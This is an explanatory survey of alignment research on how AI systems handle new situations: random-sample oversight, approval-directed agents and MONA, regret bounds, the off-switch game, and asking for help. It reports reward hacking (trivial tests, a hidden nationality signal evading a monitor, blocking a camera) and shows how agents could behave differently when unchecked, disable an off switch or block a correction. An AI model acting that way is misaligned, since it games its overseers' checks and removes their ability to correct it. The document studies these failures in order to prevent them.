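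We learn less from the experiment about what people want, because the contractors followed written rules for scoring apples and edges. It tested whether people could apply a known standard to generated video. Under the rules, a clip too blurry to follow also scored zero, the same as a view of a blank wall. Generated video is likely to be worst in the situations least like its training data, so a reward model trained this way could learn to treat "I can't tell" as "harmless". It would be safer to record "I can't tell" as a separate answer.

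### Producing the competing rules first

ReQueST finds disagreements only if its reward models happen to differ. But networks trained on the same labels often learn the same simple rule, and then they agree even where that rule is wrong. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a training method that makes the learned rules differ.

In the DivDis paper's running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so sorting these photographs by animal or by background gives the same correct labels. DivDis trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled photographs, but the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabelled photographs from the new setting must be as close as possible to statistically independent.

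Training the heads to disagree would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other would depend on the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand. An animal head and a background head then agree half the time, and one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, is zero. It would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they always agreed or always disagreed.

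A person then labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in a desert, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right. In a test on waterbirds and land birds, where the background matched the bird in every labelled image, DivDis reached 82% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two networks trained independently reached 35%. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

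Strictly speaking, this is active learning, because DivDis needs photographs of the new setting and picks its questions from them. It could work with invented cases if a generator supplied them.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe, a similar method for reward models. The researchers trained 100 heads on the same preference data, then weighted each in proportion to e^(−errors), where "errors" is the number of mistakes the head made on a few labelled examples from the new user or domain. After five examples, a head with no errors has about 20 times the weight of one with three. Five examples raised accuracy from 59% to 69% on questions that a model ought to refuse, but only from 94.0% to 94.7% for an already strong model on a broad benchmark. HyRe gave no improvement on four datasets where the inputs had changed in kind.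 The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the right rule, in which case no weighting could recover it.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong's research on concept extrapolation addresses the same problem for goals. He and Rebecca Gorman call it "model splintering" when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. Goals that rely on those concepts then break down too. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the remedy as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one.

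Suppose developers train an AI on videos of happy people. Both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" fit the data. Armstrong would have the AI generate both goals and then ask its developers which one they meant. If nobody can answer, the AI could pursue a cautious mixture, such as the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards. If the AI has ten units of effort to divide, this sum is highest when each goal gets five. Half the effort then goes into pointless videos, but the other half still goes toward making people happy.

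In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places unfamiliar situations on a continuum. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are situations where the basic categories have changed so much that it may not be clear what to do. Generating candidates still helps in those situations because it shows people what they have to decide, but asking people can't reveal a decision they haven't made.

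### Dilemmas and outliers for language models

Developers of language models can generate hypothetical situations in plain text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to test model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

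Twelve models answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and used the spread of scores to measure disagreement. Most of the models disagreed with each other on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied dilemmas. Disagreement among five OpenAI models was especially informative because OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same specification. All five answers had problems under the specification in 0.7% of cases where the models disagreed little and 9.7% of cases where they disagreed most, and many of these high-disagreement cases exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. Such gaps matter for training because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, how the conflict is settled then depends on the annotators and training algorithms rather than on the specification.

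Three language models judged compliance in this test, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. No person judged the dilemmas, so the method only finds the hypothetical questions to ask. Developers would still have to put the disputed dilemmas to people and write the answers into the specification.

*Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* scores how far each example lies from the reward model's training data, asks a trusted source for verdicts on the outliers, and updates both the reward model and the policy. The paper reports gains on standard tests of both. But an unusual case isn't always informative. Asking about the house-sitter's purple envelope would have wasted a question, since both rules led to the same verdict on it. However, outliers can reveal an error that all the candidate rules share, which a search for disagreement would miss. ReQueST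 includes both kinds of query for a similar reason.

### If the world works differently later

ReQueST assumes that actions have the same effects after deployment as in training and only the starting situations change. The drug that lets people go without sleep would break this assumption. The world model would keep predicting exhaustion after a night awake, so ReQueST would never construct a query about someone who has been awake for a week and feels fine.

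If people labelled outcomes rather than actions, their old answers would still apply when different actions produce the same outcomes. Developers can also retrain the world model once they know what has changed, or describe the new world in words, as in the generated dilemmas. People don't need a simulator to consider what they would want if nobody slept, but a description leaves more to their imagination than a simulation would.

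### If people answer the description and not the event

Someone who says they would divert a train in a hypothetical situation might freeze in front of a real one. If 70% of people approve of a plan when they read about it but only 40% would approve once it happened, asking ten thousand more people will only make developers more confident of the wrong answer. People may also need more information before they can judge a situation, as Stuart Armstrong did with the teddy bears, but they can't say so with ReQueST's three labels.

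When a question leaves out information that matters, developers can ask a separate question for each possibility. For example, they could ask about teddies that suffer and about teddies that don't, and the system could apply whichever answer fits the facts. They can also reword each question and rely only on answers that stay the same. Reddy and colleagues suggest stopping when the queries on which the reward models disagree are ones that the person also finds ambiguous. The surest check is to compare the answers with the judgments people make once similar events occur. The random sampling described in the next section could supply those judgments.

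People's judgment of a description is sometimes better than their judgment of the event itself, though. If someone had described the teddies to the shareholders beforehand, they would have answered before the AI could influence them. This is a strong reason to ask early when the system might change what people want.

### If nobody can imagine the situation

Some future situations will depend on things that neither the person nor the model has thought of. Suppose the true reward has a third feature:

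$$r = wa + (1-w)b + vc$$

If c is zero in every training example and every hypothetical query, the answers can determine w exactly but give no information about v. The policy could then do great harm through c while scoring well in every situation anyone had asked about.

A partial reply is that a query only has to separate the rules that would disagree about the future event, and doesn't have to resemble the event itself. For example, if the only candidate rules are to classify by the animal or by the background, a person's label for a cow in the desert also settles what to call a cow on an ice floe. Ten well-chosen questions might therefore cover a huge number of situations nobody has imagined. This works only when the new situation combines familiar features, so it doesn't help with v.

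Better generators can produce more values for c, but they too learn from what people have already recorded. Rahtz and colleagues raise the further difficulty that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise even when shown them. A later section covers methods to help people judge such behaviour.

People can say in advance how a system should treat cases they haven't foreseen. For example, a homeowner can't list every letter that might arrive, but can ask a house-sitter to phone about anything that looks important and unlike the usual post. This instruction works only if the house-sitter recognizes such a letter when it arrives.

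## Checking a small random sample of decisions and predicting the rest

A homeowner who can't foresee every letter could instead review a few of the house-sitter's decisions, picked at random, and let the house-sitter predict what they would have said about the rest. Similarly, in counterfactual oversight, an AI system acts on its prediction of what its overseer would say if consulted, and consults the overseer on a small random sample of decisions. Nobody has to imagine new situations beforehand, because the sample comes from situations that actually occur.

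Suppose a trading system buys any asset whose price it expects to be higher tomorrow than today. This rule fails if a government freezes the asset, or if the purchase is illegal or harms someone, and no one can list all such exceptions. A person would recognise many of them but doesn't have time to check every trade. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of a research grant to Paul Christiano, presents his proposal as a middle way between involving a person in every decision and letting a system pursue a goal with no oversight.

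### A person in the counterfactual loop

For each decision, the system does the following:

1. It predicts what the overseer would say about the options if a rare random event led to a consultation.
2. It acts on the predicted verdict.
3. It makes a random draw in which the event has a small probability, such as 0.001%.
4. If the event occurs, it sends the overseer the details of the case. The overseer's verdict then becomes a training example for later predictions.

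The system acts on its prediction even in the cases it sends to the overseer, so no action has to wait for the verdict. The overseer can therefore spend a month on a case, and could be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy. This lets the system learn to predict considered judgement instead of a hurried reaction.

The consultations are useful even though the prediction always determines the action. They give the system something definite to predict, namely what the overseer will say if the decision is sampled, and they show whether the prediction was right. They also keep the overseer in practice.

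The number of verdicts the system needs depends on what else it has learned. From the request "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes, even if it has no examples of a box being dropped. A weaker system would need more verdicts, though many similar systems could share them.

When the predictor is good, any failure is either a wrong prediction or something the overseer would have allowed anyway. Christiano suggests that predicted verdicts might be better than live ones when people have to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Developers could test this by recording the circumstances of past decisions and asking people to think them over at length. They could then see whether the system's predictions or people's immediate verdicts were closer to these considered verdicts.

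### Why the unchecked decisions resemble the checked ones

Developers usually collect training data first and deploy the system afterwards, so the two sets of situations can differ. Random checks remove this difference. Christiano gives the argument in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on a website for explanatory articles. Let x be a situation, y the system's decision, and q the probability of a check. If the draw doesn't depend on x or y, Bayes' rule gives

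$$P(x, y \mid \text{checked}) = \frac{q\,P(x, y)}{q} = P(x, y)$$

The checked decisions are therefore a fair sample of all the decisions made in the same period. Nothing distinguishes them from the unchecked ones when the learner decides, so it can do well on the checked decisions and badly on the rest only by chance.

This method depends on the system being unable to predict which decisions will be checked. Suppose the software gathers extra documents for the overseer before the system decides, but only in cases marked for checking. The system could then learn one behaviour for cases with extra documents and another for cases without them, and the checks would reveal only the first. Choosing which decisions to check after the system has made them prevents this. The random choice also has to be hard to guess, but Christiano would be surprised if it ever really required a cryptographic random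 number generator.

The verdict must also be independent of the system's prediction. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes this point about systems that answer questions. If a trusted system predicts that a share price will fall, people may sell and make the prediction come true. Developers can prevent this in the checked cases by hiding the prediction until they know the outcome. A commenter on the post points out that hiding one system's prediction may not be enough if several companies run such systems with separate random draws. Traders would still see the other predictions, so a system could learn from outcomes that other systems influenced. Overseers who use AI advice might face a similar problem.

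Finally, training has to continue, because a random sample of June's decisions gives little information about a kind of request that first arrives in July. Until some of these new requests are sampled, the system has to guess what the overseer would say about them, and it may behave badly.

### How long a rare fault can last

Suppose a system makes ten million decisions a day and overseers review 0.001% of them, or 100 a day. If each review takes an hour, that is full-time work for about 13 people, which a large company could easily afford. The table shows how often the reviewers would come across faults of different frequencies.

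| Share of decisions with the fault | Faults per day | Average time between reviews of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 27 years |

The overseer has a one in 100,000 chance of checking each occurrence of the fault, so in every row the fault occurs about 100,000 times on average before the overseer reviews an example. If each occurrence costs a dollar, the expected loss before that first review is $100,000, however common or rare the fault is.

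Finding no faults in the sample also doesn't rule out many faults overall. If the overseer finds none in n random checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/n. After a year of 36,500 checks with no faults, the rate could still be 0.008%, or about 800 faults a day.

Developers can do better by checking some kinds of decision more often, as long as they correct for this when they train the system and estimate its fault rate. Suppose the one-in-a-million fault occurs only in transfers to new recipients, which make up 1,000 decisions a day. Checking a tenth of these would double the overseer's work but find an example about once a day instead of once in 27 years. But someone has to suspect beforehand that these transfers are risky. A situation far outside the training distribution is likely to be rare when it first appears, and developers may not have thought to watch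 for it.

### Approval in place of results

A system can also use predicted verdicts to choose among many possible actions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* imagines an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent would instead predict each action's outcome and choose the action with the best outcome by its own measure. If the trading system were approval-directed, it would avoid an illegal purchase because Hugh would object, even if it expected the purchase to make money.

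This doesn't make Arthur's actions the best possible, since Hugh may fail to see the value of a good action. One could also object that Arthur might pursue goals internally, for example by choosing calculations because they help him predict Hugh. Christiano replies that Arthur could also choose his calculations based on Hugh's approval.

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* connects approval-direction to counterfactual oversight. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if someone asked him to rate the action instead of letting Arthur take it. Hugh could use Arthur's help to answer, which might let him oversee a system somewhat more capable than himself.

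Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on a similar idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that comes after it. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes it easier to get undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

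$$r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where V(s′) is the total reward it expects from the next situation onwards. MONA replaces that with

$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer foresaw.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9. The agent expects the program to score 0.7 if it has to pass thorough tests and 1.0 if it has to pass trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total score, 1.9 rather than 1.6. Under MONA, only the 0.9 counts when the agent chooses which tests to write, so it has no reason to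 prefer trivial tests, even though the grader can't tell the difference. It also has no reason to prefer thorough tests unless the overseer rewards them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward but not later ones. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. They also prove that MONA can do better than imitation. If approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to get after the agent's action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

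### What the MONA experiments found

The first experiment used the programming task. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted to behave like a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. It wrote ten tests, another copy of the model graded them, and the agent then wrote code that had to pass them. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

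After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent received more reward, but the MONA agent did better on held-out tests of whether the programs worked.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

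The ordinary agent scored higher than that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

The monitor may not be the reason the ordinary agent hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it used the hidden signal anyway. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can produce a hidden signal between two steps and that MONA removed the incentive for it.

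The third experiment used a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. But if the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect twice the reward. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not. Adding noise to the approval meant the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons led to good performance without hacking.

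The approval in this grid came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, which real overseers rarely have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead used approval from a model trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The table compares the original results with Heath's best run using calibrated learned approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
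|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath mostly ran each setting once. The agent usually fails at the task, so it may not have learned enough to find a hack. Longer training could have made it more useful or less safe.

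### Why approval should not depend on what happens

Farquhar and colleagues found that the hacking came back in the loan task when approval took into account an action's consequences, as it would if the overseer saw them before rating the action. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

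They therefore recommend that the overseer approve a plan based on whether it seems good, rather than on its results. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. If the overseer instead runs the agent to the end and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

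A MONA agent has little reason to pursue plans whose value its overseer can't see, so it can miss good ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move in their second game that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn moves like it. But the agent would also be less likely to learn harmful plans that no one understands, which is an advantage in unfamiliar situations.

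Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected answers to a test. To prevent those, the overseer has to judge individual steps correctly. A later section covers ways to help people with judgments they can't make alone.

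MONA needs approval for every step it trains on. In the two language-model experiments, other language models graded the steps. A predictor trained on people's verdicts about a random sample of steps could provide the approval instead, and further random checks would show how often the predictor was wrong.

### Low stakes and the regret bound

Random checks work best in what Christiano calls the low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. His claim that a retrained system adapts to new circumstances is limited to this setting, and he expresses it as a bound on regret, using three quantities:

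- ρ is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before feedback on one of them can change its behaviour.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Let U_t(y) be the value the system can expect if it makes decision y at step t and an aligned model makes all the later decisions. Write y_t for the system's actual decision and y*_t for the one an aligned model would make in the same situation. The total regret is then

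$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

For example, suppose an aligned model would achieve 100 over three decisions. The system's first decision lowers the best result it can still expect to 98, its second leaves it at 98, and its third lowers it to 93. The regret is 2 + 0 + 5 = 7. U already includes the long-term effects of each decision, so the problem reduces to making single decisions well.

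No term can exceed ρ, so the regret can't exceed ρT. To get a better bound, the system has to learn. Suppose it learns by gradient descent, which changes its settings a little after each piece of feedback. Let D be the distance from its starting settings to good ones, G the steepest rate at which the loss can change, and η the step size. For convex losses, the regret is at most about

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2} + \eta G^2 k T$$

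The terms account for the regret from starting in the wrong place, from overreacting to individual cases, and from delay. The last term grows with k because the settings can move up to k steps before feedback on a decision takes effect. With η = D/(G√T) and ρ = DG, an upper bound on how much the loss can change over a distance D, the total is ρ(1 + k)√T. This gives Christiano's bound, regret of order ρk√T.

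This is useful because √T grows more slowly than T. If k is 1,000 and T is 100 million, the bound is about 0.1ρ per decision. After 10 billion decisions, it falls to 0.01ρ.

### When the bound says nothing

If k reaches √T, the bound becomes ρT, which is no better than assuming that every decision is as bad as possible. A system that makes ten million decisions a day makes about 3.65 billion in a year. The square root of this is about 60,000, and the system makes that many decisions in about nine minutes. Feedback would have to take effect within that time for the bound to be better than the worst case after a year. With monthly retraining, k is 300 million, and the bound would be no better than the worst case for about 25 million years.

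A smaller step size gives a better result. As in the earlier control example, a slower loop has to correct more gently. With η = D/(G√(kT)), the regret bound is of order ρ√(kT), which becomes uninformative only once k reaches T. With monthly retraining, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 29% of the worst possible loss after a year and 9% after ten years. That is an improvement, but it still allows a lot of harm.

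Checking only a sample of decisions also weakens the bound. Even without delay, the average regret per decision is then of order ρ/√n, where n is the number of checks. With 36,500 checks in a year, this is about 0.5% of ρ per decision, or 19 million times ρ in total. The loss could be around $190,000 if the worst decision costs a cent, and around $19 trillion if it costs a million dollars, which makes the bound useless in that case.

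The derivation also assumes convex losses, where moving downhill always leads towards the best settings, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold if the comparison is with the best aligned model that training can find, because imperfect training limits aligned and unaligned models alike. He thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this, but would revise his view if others contradicted it.

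The bound is also only as useful as the objective is accurate. No overseer can compute U exactly, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. If the overseer reliably prefers flattery, training can achieve low regret by the overseer's standard and still produce a model that consistently flatters. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting partly to study this problem separately from rare disasters.

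He doesn't think low stakes make a system harmless. Suppose safeguards ensure that any large change to governments or infrastructure takes thousands of small steps. Things could still get much worse if people didn't understand what each step was doing.

### When a few decisions matter a great deal

In the low-stakes setting, developers must be able to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before it does serious damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI agent hack* reports that an OpenAI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until around 20 July. A bound on average performance offers little protection when the harm is over before developers can begin to correct the system.

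Christiano replies by dividing alignment roughly into two parts, the low-stakes problem and the handling of catastrophes. He starts with the low-stakes problem because he can define it precisely. Solving it would be real progress, and researchers who got stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem too. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but a developer who deploys a system needs solutions to both parts.

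Some catastrophes would also undermine the checks. *Counterfactual Oracles* points out that a hostile person or AI might take control of the verdicts used in training, and a system that predicted this might start serving the new overseer before that happened. Random checks also can't reveal a goal that matches the overseer's verdicts only while the checks are working. If a single decision is enough to disable the checks, a verdict on that decision would come too late. For errors that can't be undone, the system would need to recognise the danger and ask a person before acting, as the next section discusses.

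## Asking for help when the system is uncertain

A system that asks a person before acting can avoid errors that can't be undone. To do this, it needs a reason to ask rather than carry on, and a way to recognise when it should ask.

### The incentive to block revision

Shah points out that the most obvious design gives a system a reason to ignore feedback. The system keeps an estimate of the reward, updates it from feedback, and always takes the action that is best by the current estimate. But it also uses the current estimate to judge plans that would stop the updates, so it will choose such a plan if that plan scores best.

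Suppose an office robot estimates that it earns 10 points a day for throwing away loose papers and 2 for filing them. Tomorrow its owner will tell it to file them. Over 100 days, the robot would earn 10 + 99 × 2 = 208 points if it listened and 1,000 if it blocked her message. The correction looks like a loss because the robot scores all 100 days by its current estimate, which the correction would replace.

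Now suppose the robot's goal is to do whatever the owner wants, and it thinks throwing away and filing are equally likely to be what she wants. The right choice is worth 10 points a day and the wrong one −10. If the robot ignores her message, it can expect 0 points a day. If it listens, it can expect 0 on the first day and 10 on each of the other 99. The same message is now worth 990 points, so the robot has a reason to seek it out.

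The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to do what an envelope says. It starts making paperclips, but stops when someone tells it that the envelope says something else. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley studies a formal version called an assistance game, in which a person and a system both work towards the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a 2025 method by Laidlaw and colleagues as the first to scale to large assistance games. The method handled a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

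### Inverse reward design

Developers often write a reward function themselves, but a system can still be uncertain about what they want. Inverse reward design treats the function they wrote as evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, whom AXRP (2021) interviewed about the idea, developed it with Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the environment where they test it, so the choice gives little evidence of what they would want in other environments.

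For example, the goals "maximise the score" and "win the race" might lead a boat to behave identically on every training course. A system that reads the reward function this way considers both goals equally likely. If it later finds a course where it could score more points by never finishing, it can ask which goal the designers meant, or look for a route that does well by both.

Suppose a robot trained on grass and dirt comes across lava. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses the lava, while the detour takes 16. The robot loses 1 point per step. The designers' reward function has no penalty for lava, but any penalty would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe. If crossing the lava loses either 0 or 100 points, the direct route scores −10 or −110, while the detour always scores −16. The original method plans for the worst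 case and takes the detour. A robot that maximised its average score would also take the detour if it put the chance that lava is harmful above 6%.

Planning for the worst case can also make a system useless, since almost anything unfamiliar might be harmful. Still, caution makes sense in general because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change nobody asked for will probably make things worse.

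Searching through many plans is another reason for caution, because the plan that looks best is often one the system has overrated. If a million plans are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking plan will seem almost 5 points better than it is. Correcting for this changes the choice only if the system can tell which estimates are less reliable.

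### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, from a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, a system can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it acts. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good, she allows it only when it is, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

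In general, if U is the action's unknown value to the person,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of letting a perfectly informed person decide, and the right side is the best the system can do alone. The system therefore never loses by deferring to such a person, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the system gives the action a probability p of being good, and the person decides correctly with probability q. Acting is then worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p + q − 1), so deferring is better only if q is greater than p. The table shows the results for a person who is right 95% of the time.

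| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.49 |

### When the system has learned enough to stop deferring

As the system learns what the person wants, its confidence rises, as in the lower rows of the table. Above 95% confidence, it would do better, by its own estimate, to stop deferring. This is the "fully updated deference" objection.

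The system may even discount a direct attempt to stop it. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that an action is good (odds of 999 to 1), and a person presses the off switch. She is 19 times as likely to press it if the action is bad as she is if the action is good. The odds fall to about 53 to 1, so the system is still 98% sure that the action is good and concludes that she has made a mistake. It might therefore disable the switch in advance, learn whatever else it needs by observing people, and then act on what it learns.

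Shah replies that this isn't necessarily bad. If the system's candidate rewards include the true one and it learns correctly from the evidence, its confidence is justified and the person is mistaken 98% of the time. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong. A system whose candidate rewards include only the two features in the earlier example, solving the problem and pleasing the user, could become certain how to weigh them and still do harm through a third that was left out. Shah concludes that uncertainty about the reward is not enough to make a system accept shutdown when its designers have made such a mistake.

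Overman and Bayati mention two later results. Garber and colleagues (2025) showed that a system with private information may resist shutdown even when its goals match the person's. Nayebi (2025) proposed a system that ranks its objectives in strict order and accepts correction without needing to be uncertain about what people want.

### Errors that cannot be undone

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when a system has to ask for help in order to be safe, but not whether it would have an incentive to avoid asking. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error.

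At each step t, the system sees a situation x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If each step is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though the average payoff would be 0.9999. Raising that chance to 99% would require reducing the risk per step to about one in a million.

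Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's. Because a catastrophe can't be undone, total regret has to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. When errors are recoverable, only the average regret per step has to approach zero. The share of steps on which the system asks for help should also approach zero, since otherwise the system would continue to rely heavily on the mentor.

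A system has zero regret if it performs as well as its mentor, even if the mentor has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a task with almost complete safety, it may be better not to use AI for it.

The system never sees the payoffs, because a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer carries over to similar situations. They call this local generalization:

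$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here π^m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x. The inequality limits how much the risk can change if the system uses her answer from another situation, x′. If L is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, using her answer from x′ adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

### Why similarity is not enough

The first theorem shows that, even with local generalization, any system that asks for help at a rate approaching zero has a worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, such a system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the system knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

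The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. There are many more sections than questions the system can ask, so it has to guess in most of them.

Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the system asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question. If the system guesses wrong half the time in those sections, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period is about 1 in 77,000.

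### How a system can ask less and stay safe

The second theorem is positive, but it needs the further assumption that the mentor follows a rule from a limited class that the system knows. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below some distance. The system can then infer what she would do in many other cases from each answer. If she brakes at 20 metres, she would also brake at 10, and if she doesn't brake at 60, she wouldn't at 80.

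The VC dimension measures how limited a class is. It is the largest number of situations for which the class's rules can produce every possible assignment of two actions. It is 1 for the braking rules and grows with the number of sections in the negative example. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations that aren't concentrated too narrowly. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension has to be finite.

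The algorithm combines two methods:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and chooses one at random in proportion to the weights. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that got her answer wrong.
2. On the other steps, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If even that situation is too different, it asks.

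The random questions limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the similarity check limits how much each one adds to the risk. For example, if L is 1 and the system asks whenever the distance is more than 0.0001, each mistake adds at most 0.01%, so 100 mistakes add at most 1%.

With the right settings, both the total regret and the share of questions approach zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues argue that a system that can learn a class of rules when catastrophe is impossible can also learn it when catastrophe is possible, provided it can ask for help. Without local generalization, this would fail even for a limited class, because the system might have to make no mistakes at all.

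### What the assumption implies far outside the training distribution

Local generalization weakens with distance. If L is 0.5, an answer from a situation at distance 2 comes with no guarantee, because the risk could increase by 100 percentage points. The mentor's answer might still be right in the new situation, but the theory gives the system no reason to rely on it. The system has to keep asking until it has collected answers throughout the new region.

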